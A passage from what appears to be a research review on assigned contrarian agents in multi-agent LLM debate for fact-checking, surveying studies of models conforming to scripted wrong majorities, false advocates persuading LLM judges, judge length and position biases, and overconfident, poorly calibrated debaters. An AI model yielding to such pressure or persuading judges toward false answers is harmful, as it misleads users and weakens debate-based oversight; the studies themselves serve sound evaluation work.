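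Labels on a message also affected how much it influenced models. Batra and colleagues described the author of an argument as a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. A designer could therefore label a contrarian's sources with an honest account of their reliability. Climinator's prompts instead presented every document as reliable. Nobody appears to have tested labels based on track record or reliability in a debate with a contrarian.

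### One dissenter against a group

The agents in these debates disagreed on their own from the start. Two other experiments controlled what the opposing side said, and they more closely resemble the situation of an outnumbered contrarian.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. A language model first completed a factual statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The study counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, so every switch to the peers' answer was a harmful flip.

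Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three unanimous peers on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. A single peer persuaded a model on 0% to 10% of questions. Adding peers did not always increase the effect, since Gemma gave in on 25% of questions with three peers but only 8% with five.

Agents were also easier to sway when they could not see their own previous answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three peers 89% of the time when that answer was hidden and 8% of the time when it was visible. Summarizing or trimming the transcript between rounds to save money might therefore make agents much more vulnerable to an opponent.

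Some agents that gave in still had the relevant knowledge. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activity to look for the intermediate fact that nobody had mentioned, in this example Spain. When an agent's earlier answer was hidden, all four models still represented that fact while stating the majority's answer. The researchers caution that this is a represented premise, not a belief. The finding does fit Mansuri and colleagues' distinction between an agent's public and private answers, and it suggests that a judge should not treat every agent that changes sides as persuaded.

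Qian studied debates on opinion questions between pairs of agents drawn from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. At selected points, he privately instructed one agent to take the opposite side to the message it was answering, and the other agent then replied. He compared 300 such exchanges with how the same exchanges had originally continued.

| Response of the agent that faced the opponent | Original debate | Forced opposition |
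|---|---|---|
| Reported leaning toward disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Reported strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Changed its chosen option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Forced opposition tripled the disagreement that the other agent reported but changed its answer in only about four more cases out of 300. It did lower Qwen's endorsement of its earlier position from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, more than twice the fall in the original debates. Inkling's rating barely changed.

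Qian argues that an opponent rarely raises a point the other agent lacks, because both work from the same prompt and similar knowledge. His result agrees with the small effect of one peer in Ni and Zou's experiment. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the opinion questions have no correct answers and each exchange ended after one reply.

### Permanent opponents and triggered ones

An opposing agent can speak on every question or only under certain conditions. None of these experiments compares the two designs directly, but several results are relevant to the choice.

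The clearest experiment, *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of deciding when to overrule the majority in a debate. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, with two rounds per debate. The debates ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of those (25.5%).

| Rule for the 686 splits | Wrong majorities corrected | Correct majorities overturned | Change in accuracy over all questions |
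|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Trained classifier decides | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

The break-even condition explains the middle row. With 511 correct majorities and 175 wrong ones, the repair rate has to be 2.9 times the rate of harmful flips. GPT-4o repaired 40% of the wrong majorities and overturned 18% of the correct ones, a ratio of 2.2. The classifier repaired 22% and overturned under 2%, a ratio of nearly 13. The classifier relies mostly on patterns in the debate, such as how many endorsements each side received, rather than on its own answer to the question.

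The figure for always trusting the minority is probably too pessimistic. It is based on the assumption that the majority was right in every split where the minority was wrong. Combined with the reported overall accuracy, this would mean that the majority was right on 74.5% of the splits and 74.2% of all the other questions, so agreement among three models would be no sign that an answer was right. More likely, both sides were wrong in many splits, and overruling the majority there doesn't reduce accuracy. The classifier's gain may also be overstated, because the researchers chose its threshold separately for each benchmark using the same predictions that they scored. The best single threshold gave a gain of 1.08 points.

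Even with those reservations, selective trust in a dissenter did much better than constant trust. If an agent dissents on every claim, true or false, its dissent does not help a judge identify doubtful claims, and only the content of its argument can. Six of the classifier's nine harmful flips came when the lone dissenter was GPT-4o mini, whose assigned role told it to verify logic rigorously and resist conformity. The classifier counts persistence in a minority's favor, but an agent told to persist will do so whether or not it is right.

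Disagreement that arises without instructions can be useful. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, groups that started without a clear majority got about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right in the end, after the researchers accounted for the agents' initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. This correlation does not show that deliberately creating disagreement would have the same effect.

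A triggered opponent could instead speak only when agents agree early, because quick agreement may hide a shared mistake. Batra and colleagues' figures on unanimous errors give this concern some support. But on settled questions, verdicts are also most likely to be right when agents agree early. Suppose three agents check 100 claims and agree immediately on 90, of which 89 are right, while their majority is right on 8 of the other 10. An opponent triggered by agreement would challenge 89 correct verdicts for a chance to correct one error, while an opponent triggered by disagreement would challenge 8 correct verdicts for a chance to correct two. Agreement is the better trigger only where groups are often unanimously wrong.

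The health-misinformation checker in the previous section debates only when its sources disagree, so it cannot catch a mistake that all its sources and agents share. The errors that Pavlíček and colleagues' models had in common suggest that such mistakes are common on difficult benchmarks.

### Different models against assigned roles

If an opponent helps because its reasoning differs, a differently trained model might work better than a copy of the same model prompted to disagree. The evidence is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how strong the added model is.

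In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of the group with one copy of each model by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on math. These gains are weak evidence for diversity because the group still did worse than its best member. After debate, it scored 63.4% on MMLU, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. It also trailed GPT-4o mini by 9.4 points on commonsense questions and 3.0 on math. Debate recovered part of the accuracy the group had lost by including weaker models.

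Diversity worked somewhat better among strong models. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, a mixed team of strong reasoners did slightly but consistently better than three copies of one strong model. However, the mixed team's members also differed from the copied model in individual ability, so the comparison does not separate the effect of diversity from that of ability. No mixture made up for having only weak agents on a team.

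Mixing models can also increase disagreement without making agents change their answers much more often. In Qian's experiment, under hostile instructions, 43.7% of replies between two models from different developers leaned toward disagreement, compared with 12.0% between copies of the same model. But agents changed their chosen option in 4.8% of turns in the mixed pairs and 4.1% in the identical ones. The debates in *Minority Sentinel* can't isolate the effect of mixing models, because each of the three models also had its own role.

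Role prompts and model choice may both matter less than what the agents know. Qian recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools, but did not test this. Mansuri and colleagues measured large gains when each agent held a different clue, which is consistent with his recommendation. A fact-checker could apply it by having one agent read assessment reports and another read recent journal abstracts, as Climinator's mainstream advocates do.

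Different information is useful only if it is sound. Climinator's contrarian and Becker and colleagues' misinformed agents also had their own material, but it mostly led to errors. An agent with good evidence that the others lack can correct them without being told to disagree. Telling an agent to disagree when its evidence is poor makes it more insistent.

### From exam questions to settled claims

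How well these results transfer depends first on the starting accuracy. The table applies the break-even condition to five starting accuracies from the experiments and to a fact-checker that starts at 97% accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy before opposition or debate | How many times likelier repairs must be than flips | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues | 17.3% | 0.2 | debate gained 52 points |
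| Counterintuitive arithmetic, Smit and colleagues | 50% | 1 | strong opposition helped |
| Medical exam questions, Smit and colleagues | 60% | 1.5 | a mostly agreeable devil did best |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-4o mini, Wynn and colleagues | 75.6% | 3.1 | debate lost 0.8 points |
| Grade-school math, GPT-4o mini, Wynn and colleagues | 94.0% | 15.7 | debate gained 0.4 points |
| Settled claims, accurate checker | 97% | 32 | |

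The last two changes are within the noise. They suggest that a strong group loses little in a cooperative discussion, but none of its members was told to defend a wrong answer.

Ni and Zou's experiment comes closest to testing an assigned contrarian. Its questions have known answers, the models started out right, and the peers defended falsehoods. A single peer made models flip to a wrong answer on at most 10% of questions. If a lone contrarian made an agent with 97% accuracy flip on 10% of questions and never led it to correct a mistake, the agent's accuracy would fall to about 87%. A vote among several agents would prevent much of this loss. If three agents each flipped on 10% of the claims independently, a majority would flip on only 2.8%. Copies of the same model would probably flip on the same claims more often than independent agents would.

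The 10% figure could be too high for a real fact-checker, because Ni and Zou's models have between 4 and 27 billion parameters and larger ones may be harder to sway. It could also be too low, because the scripted peers in the basic condition only stated an answer, while an assigned contrarian would give reasoning on every claim. Batra and colleagues found that another agent's reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as its bare answer did.

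Most of these tests also make the agent choose a substantive answer, without the option of "not enough information". Much of the damage in Climinator's first round and among DebateCV's untrained moderators involved that verdict. An agent that keeps its answer on a forced-choice question might have switched to a neutral verdict if one had been available. Qwen endorsed its own position less strongly after forced opposition, which is a reason to expect that some agents would switch.

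## Language-model judges facing an advocate for a false answer

An assigned contrarian usually argues before a judge that also reads the other side's arguments. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this setup in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using the same model family for every role. Their false advocate resembles a contrarian assigned to dispute a settled claim, because it must defend an answer that the experimenters know is wrong.

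### The override rate

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One question is whether sharks can get cancer (they can). For each question, one agent received the correct answer and wrote a neutral explanation of it. Another received a plausible wrong answer and defended it forcefully, without admitting any doubt. The judge read both texts in random order, chose the one it considered factually correct, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna set ten different word limits for the agents' texts, from 30 to 300 words.

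The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted form gives more weight to verdicts that the judge is sure of. If $w_i$ is 1 when the judge picks the false answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its confidence, then

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad \text{weighted override rate} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

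The confidence $c_i$ is the product of two measures. In Agarwal and Khanna's example, the judge rates its confidence at 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as its final words is 0.92, so the combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. This is not a probability of being right, since a judge that was guessing between the two answers would be right about half the time but score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

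A high weighted rate doesn't prove that the judge was confident in its mistakes, because weighting only reflects how its confidence when wrong compares with its confidence when right. Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 30 of 100 questions. If its confidence is the same on every question, the weighted rate is 30%, whether that confidence is high or low. If its confidence is 0.736 on those 30 questions and 0.9 on the other 70, the rate is about 26%. If the two confidence levels are swapped, it is about 34%. The judges in this study were usually less confident when they were wrong, so their unweighted override rates were probably somewhat higher than the weighted rates that Agarwal and Khanna plot.

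Most models had their lowest weighted rate when answers were 90 to 120 words long. With longer answers, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs and longer ones give the false advocate more room to persuade, but they did not test this explanation.

Science questions had one of the higher weighted rates, which would be a bad sign for fact-checking, but Agarwal and Khanna warn that some of the high-scoring categories contain few questions and have wide confidence intervals. Most models also had higher weighted rates on ordinary questions than on those labeled adversarial in the benchmark, so questions that look easy are not necessarily safe.

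The study did not test the judge answering alone. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular errors, so the judge may have preferred some of the false answers before reading any argument. An override could therefore be a harmful flip or an error the judge would have made anyway, so the results can't be used in the break-even condition.

### Role and rhetoric

The prompts told the truthful agent to avoid persuasion and the agent defending the false answer to persuade as hard as it could. A judge that preferred committed arguments to dry ones would therefore have produced overrides even if it had no bias toward false answers. The researchers ran only one of the four pairings of neutral and persuasive agents, and they would have needed all four to separate the effect of persuasive style from the effect of falsehood.

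In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain explanation of the wrong answer lowered this rate by 12.7 points, and a deliberately persuasive argument lowered it by 12.5. Generic text that did not support the specific answer did not have this effect.

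If the same holds for text, much of the false advocate's influence in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment may have come from giving reasons at all, and toning down its language would not remove that influence. But their truthful agent also gave reasons, which should offset some of it, whereas Cai and colleagues' judges saw only one explanation at a time.

Explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, with plain explanations reducing these rejections by 10.7 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

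### Why persuasive debaters can also help the truth

An earlier experiment seems to contradict Agarwal and Khanna. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the correct answer and the other the most plausible wrong one. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, greater persuasiveness made the verdicts less accurate.

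| | Agarwal and Khanna | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the true answer | explains neutrally | argues to win |
| Agent with the false answer | argues to win | argues to win |
| Rounds | one | three |
| Evidence | the agents' own text | quotations that software checks against the story |
| Judge's accuracy without arguments | not measured | 48% |

Both results can hold because a debate depends on the difference in strength between the two sides. Khan and colleagues expressed this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the true side has rating $E_T$ and the false side $E_F$, the chance that the judge picks the true answer is

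$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_F-E_T)/400}}$$

A 200-point rating lead gives the true side a 76% chance of winning, which happens to match the accuracy that model judges reached with the most persuasive debaters. Raising both ratings equally does not change that chance. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, extra persuasiveness helped the true side more, so its lead grew. An instruction not to persuade shrinks the lead. If it lowered the true side's rating by 300 points, a 200-point lead would become a 100-point deficit, and the judge would be right only 36% of the time.

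The checked quotations probably also favored the truth. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and rose when they removed the arguments instead. The arguments therefore helped the false side, and Agarwal and Khanna's judges had only arguments to rely on.

The lack of rebuttals in Agarwal and Khanna's study may matter less than it seems. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that nearly all the benefit of its debates came from a critic's first message. But that critic had already read the answer it was criticizing, while Agarwal and Khanna's agents wrote without seeing each other's text.

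A fact-checker that adds a contrarian could resemble either experiment. Climinator gave its contrarian and mainstream advocates similar instructions apart from the stance, so it did not restrict the mainstream side as Agarwal and Khanna did. But Khan and colleagues' judge started at chance accuracy, where the break-even condition is far easier to meet than at Climinator's 97%.

### Length, position and overconfidence

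Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favored longer arguments, even when those arguments were of lower quality. The judges also favored answers in certain positions and sometimes reversed a verdict when the two answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident. They were overconfident in general, and they sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, although their prompt told them not to. To limit the length and position biases, the researchers capped the length of arguments and had the judges evaluate every debate in both orders.

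Agarwal and Khanna gave both agents the same word limit and randomized the order. Randomizing stops position bias from favoring one side, but the bias still causes errors. A judge that always picked the first answer would have an override rate of about 50% even if neither agent persuaded it.

The order in which answers appear still affects newer judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 13 models to compare pairs of answers in both orders and counted the pairs on which a model's two verdicts conflicted.

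| Judge | Answers of varied quality | Answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B is about the size of Agarwal and Khanna's models. If order alone had decided 22% of their questions, about 11% would have ended in overrides by chance. This estimate is rough because the 22% also includes random variation and ties, and many of the comparisons were about general quality rather than truth. A designer can check for order effects by running the judge twice, with the contrarian first and then last, and treating a changed verdict as a warning.

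The preference for length has also persisted. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's answer. In one comparison, the target adopted the persuader's answer 46.3% of the time. Adding meaningless filler raised this to 62.3%, compared with 65.8% when the persuader included its actual reasoning. A contrarian with a higher word limit than its opponents could therefore gain influence without better arguments.

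### Whether stronger judges resist

More capable judges are generally less susceptible to an advocate for a false answer, but they can still be swayed. The most relevant test is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Both sides argued to win, over three turns of up to 100 words. Model judges with no assigned beliefs chose between the statements before and after the debate.

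| Judge | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, must have abandoned at least a third of its correct answers to fall that far. Gemini 3 Flash started at 93% accuracy, so just to break even it had to repair wrong answers at about 13 times the rate at which it abandoned correct ones. Unless its gain was chance, it must have repaired at least 43% of its errors. The debate also included a capable advocate for the truth, which could account for the repairs, so the result does not show that the false advocate was useful.

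In Cai and colleagues' experiment, plain explanations lowered judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points for the open models and by 4 to 8 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Within each of the three open families, the largest model's rejection rate fell least.

However, a small drop can mean that the judge was already performing poorly. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the answers being judged, rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones before it saw any explanation. Luna had appeared resistant, but on a separate set of images it accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations. Cai and colleagues also found that persuasive explanations led judges to make errors on easy questions that they could answer correctly alone. Those questions are the closest their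 study comes to settled claims.

Zhao and colleagues tested models on exam questions the models had first answered correctly, so every switch to the persuader's answer was a change from right to wrong. Each model heard only the persuader, as in consultancy. Weaker models switched more often, and the persuader's strength made less difference than the model's own. Letting a model reason step by step before replying reduced its switching by 3.4 points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was visible.

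*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of COVID-19 and climate claims, the subject matter closest to Climinator's. Both became much less accurate when a lone adviser argued for the wrong side. Even in debates, GPT-4o's verdicts depended on who spoke first and how strong the debaters were. Qwen was swayed as much by a weak adviser as by a strong one. These results are a reason not to let a contrarian speak last or be the only one a judge hears.

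In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 judge configurations opposing arguments on 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges. Four models of differing skill wrote the arguments, and the researchers assigned them to sides at random. The stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time before the large proprietary judges and 64% to 70% before the large open ones, compared with the 50% expected if judges ignored the quality of advocacy. The small GPT-5-nano, when allowed the least reasoning, was among the hardest to sway. Suttle and Lillis caution that a judge can be this hard to sway because it fails to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. The cases have no agreed right answer, so the study measures how much advocacy influences judges, not how often it leads them into error.

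Elasky and colleagues found that a judge benefited from a critic when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems, and let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only the model that proposed the answer. Both conditions held in those three pairings, and neither held in the other two. In one of those two, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% once a critic joined.

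An assigned contrarian fails the first condition because its role is to object to every consensus claim. Any benefit would depend on the judge checking the evidence the contrarian cites, and gpt-oss-20B's results suggest that adding an opponent can make some judges check less.

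## Measurements of confidence during debate

A contrarian can change how confident a system is in its verdict without changing the verdict. Three kinds of confidence are involved. A debater's confidence is how sure one agent is of its answer, or of winning. The judge's confidence is how sure it is of the verdict after reading the arguments. The system's confidence is the number a user sees, which may be the judge's rating or a combination of several agents' ratings. These can move in different directions, since a contrarian may become more confident while the judge becomes less so. Most available measurements are of debaters' confidence.

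### Useful doubt and inflated doubt

Lowering a judge's confidence can help or hurt. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and states 90% confidence every time. Three opponents each lower the judge's average confidence to 78% without changing any verdict.

| | Confidence on the 80 right verdicts | Confidence on the 20 wrong verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 90% | 90% | 0.170 |
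| Useful doubt | 85% | 50% | 0.068 |
| Uniform doubt | 78% | 78% | 0.160 |
| Inflated doubt | 75% | 90% | 0.212 |

An opponent can lower the judge's confidence mainly on wrong verdicts (useful doubt) or mainly on right ones (inflated doubt). Uniform doubt improves the Brier score slightly because the judge was overconfident, but scaling down the judge's numbers would give the same improvement. An opponent therefore helps only if it lowers confidence more on wrong verdicts than on right ones. ECE can hide this difference, as in the earlier 97-of-100 example. Here ECE is 10 points without an opponent, 2 with uniform doubt and 22 with useful doubt.

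AUROC measures separation more directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, useful doubt scores 1, uniform doubt 0.5 and inflated doubt 0.

The test is much harder to pass on settled claims. If a judge with accuracy $a$ states confidence $c_R$ on its right verdicts and $c_W$ on its wrong ones, then

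$$\text{Brier} = a(1-c_R)^2 + (1-a)\,c_W^2$$

The judge in the 97-of-100 example, which always states 97% confidence, has a Brier score of about 0.029. If an opponent lowers its confidence on right verdicts by 5 points, its confidence on wrong verdicts must fall by about 10 points to keep the score from getting worse. A 10-point drop on right verdicts requires a 32-point drop on wrong ones. If the drop on right verdicts exceeds about 14 points, the score gets worse however far confidence on wrong verdicts falls.

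*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a software engineering experiment in which agents estimated whether finished code had solved its task. A second version of the prompt told them to search for bugs first. For a GPT model, this lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 but left AUROC at about 0.55, so the added doubt was mostly uniform across correct and incorrect solutions. For a Claude model, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, so some of the added doubt helped separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The agents were initially extremely overconfident, which left far more room for improvement than an accurate fact-checker has. The prompt also told them to look for faults without telling them to conclude that there were any.

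### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. Only one side can win, so two calibrated estimates should add up to about 100%. An estimate of 80% may be justified, for example by a weaker opponent or an easier side, but then the opponent's estimate should be about 20%.

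The win rate averaged over both sides is always 50%, so the debaters were overconfident by 23 percentage points at the start and 33 at the end. Prasad and Nguyen's panel of AI judges was unreliable, but this does not affect these figures, which do not depend on who won. The judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

Confidence also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models started at 50.0% and still ended at 57.1%. Asking each debater to consider why its opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points, which was better than most other changes.

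Policy motions have no settled answer, and the debaters rated their chance of winning, not the truth of the motion. A model that has to deny human-caused warming might be less sure of winning than one with a reasonable case on a policy motion. Even so, a designer should not expect a contrarian to report falling confidence as the other side refutes it.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* measured how confident debating agents were in their verdicts on claims with known labels, including scientific claims. The agents were a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, and each rated its own confidence. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, but it was not an assigned contrarian because it could accept a claim.

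The agents' confidence after the second round had a correlation of 0.10 with whether they were right and 0.69 with their confidence in the first round. Confidence became slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606, but it remained a poor guide. The study has no matching panel without a skeptic, so the improvement may have come from the second reading rather than the skeptic. A panel that heard the skeptic first leaned toward rejecting claims, and accuracy on scientific claims ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order of speakers.

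### Agents that exchange confidence scores

If agents' confidence is some guide to whether they are right, it could help a debate settle on the better answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested this with a system called ConfMAD. Two agents independently answer a question and each give a confidence score from 0 to 100. They then debate for two more rounds, seeing each other's reasoning, answers and scores. If they still disagree at the end, the system takes the answer with the higher score.

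ConfMAD obtains a confidence score either by asking the agent for a number or by computing one from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If the answer has $n$ tokens, the computed score is the $n$th root of the product of their probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 60%.

The system then adjusts the raw scores using questions with known answers. In Platt scaling, the most reliable of the methods tested, it fits a curve

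$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $A$ and $B$ are fitted numbers. Histogram binning instead replaces each score with the share of correct answers among those with similar scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores for each token by a fitted constant before turning them into probabilities.

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge with known answers. Adding confidence scores based on Platt-scaled token probabilities to the debates raised accuracy on MMLU from 78.3% to 83.3% with Llama and from 80.5% to 83.5% with Phi.

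Calibration did not always improve accuracy. With Phi on MMLU, accuracy was 80.1% with raw token probabilities and 83.5% with Platt scaling. With Llama on a set of math problems, it was 73.0% with the agents' raw stated scores and 72.5% with the calibrated ones. With Phi on an arithmetic benchmark, histogram binning reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 67.5%.

A debate uses confidence scores to compare agents. Platt scaling with an increasing curve changes a model's scores but keeps its own answers in the same order, so it can help only by making the two models' scores comparable. On MMLU with Phi, when the agents disagreed and one was right, the correct agent had the higher raw score in 60.8% of cases at the start and only 27.3% after one round of debate. With Platt scaling, the figures were 66.8% and 57.5%. Calibration helps little where raw scores already favor the correct agent, and histogram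 binning can make the comparison worse. On a set of reasoning tasks, it pushed GPT-4o mini's scores well below Phi's even when GPT-4o mini was right.

Lin and Hooi also ran the angel-and-devil design without confidence scores. It was less accurate than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 10 points. They attribute this to the negative agent, which had to oppose correct answers it would otherwise have given.

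Calibrated scores could limit an assigned contrarian's influence, but only if the designer fits the calibration curve to the contrarian's own record. A contrarian is nearly always wrong on settled claims, so its calibrated score would be close to zero however sure it sounded. ConfMAD fits its curves to agents' freely chosen opening answers. Such a curve would greatly overrate the same model's answers once it was told to oppose the consensus. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to state calibrated confidence during the debate, with rewards for accuracy and calibration, but a contrarian's instructions would conflict with those rewards.

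### Token probabilities as a warning sign

A language model gives each candidate for the next token a probability, so a passage full of improbable choices may also be a sign of weak reasoning. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, tested this idea on student essays. An advocate argued for an essay's strengths on one grading criterion and a skeptic argued for its weaknesses, both running on GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini then rated the quality of each argument and flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence.

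A companion paper, *The Confident Liar*, reports that token probabilities correlated with rated quality at an average of 0.335 for the advocate and 0.177 for the skeptic. Token probabilities detected the advocate's severe failures with an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.634 for the skeptic's. The skeptic's tokens were also less probable on average through the middle of its responses. These figures are averages of Keramati and colleagues' results for two sets of essays, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. Both report the best of many probability measures for each role, which probably makes the signal look stronger than it would be on new essays.

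The results suggest that a system would have more trouble monitoring an opponent than a supporter, but this may not hold for debates about scientific claims. The essay skeptic's failures were mostly breaches of procedure, such as discussing the placeholders that hide names in the essays when it had been told to ignore them, while the advocate's were exaggerations and inventions. A contrarian defending a false scientific claim would also be under pressure to exaggerate and invent, so its token probabilities might give more warning than the skeptic's did.

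Nobody has tested that on claims. Essay quality has no settled answer, and the researchers compared the token probabilities only with another model's ratings. A fluent argument for a popular myth could consist almost entirely of probable tokens.

### Varying the intensity of opposition

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that opposition can improve calibration. Its controller, MACI, changes how strongly two agents oppose each other during a debate. Each agent gives a probability for every answer it considers. MACI instructs the agents to challenge each other aggressively at a contentiousness setting of 0.9 and to build on points of agreement at 0.5.

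The debate's contentiousness starts at 0.7 if the evidence is good and the agents mostly agree, at 0.9 if the evidence is poor and they disagree, and at 0.8 otherwise. After each round, a moderator measures how far apart the agents' probabilities are and how much the uncertainty in their combined answer has fallen. When progress on either measure stalls, the moderator lowers the contentiousness. When uncertainty stops falling, it also raises the minimum quality of evidence that agents can use. The debate ends once both measures have stalled for several rounds in a row and the evidence is good enough.

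In one case, a patient had a high fever, a rash and pain behind the eyes. GPT-4o began with a 60% probability of dengue, while Gemini proposed an unspecified viral infection. Over three rounds, the contentiousness fell from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, and the agents converged on dengue, the correct diagnosis, at 60% and chikungunya at 35%. Nearly all the disagreement was gone by the end, but substantial doubt remained between the two diseases, which have similar symptoms.

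The main test used 1,500 diagnosis cases and pairs of models drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fixed-opposition baseline in the table is the angel-and-devil design.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 0.126 | 0.187 |
| Vote of 20 answers | 73.9% | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Fixed opposition | 74.1% | 0.103 | 0.173 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 0.081 | 0.158 |
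| MACI with constant high contentiousness | 73.9% | 0.112 | not given |
| MACI with constant low contentiousness | 71.8% | 0.099 | not given |
| MACI without the evidence-quality filter | 72.6% | 0.121 | not given |

Even debates with fixed opposition were better calibrated than a single model or a vote. Their Brier scores were also better, so the improvement was not just an artifact of ECE. Scheduling the opposition improved calibration further, by about the same amount. Constant high contentiousness was more accurate than constant low contentiousness but had a worse ECE. The evidence filter seems to have mattered at least as much as the schedule, since ECE rose most when Chang and Chang removed the filter.

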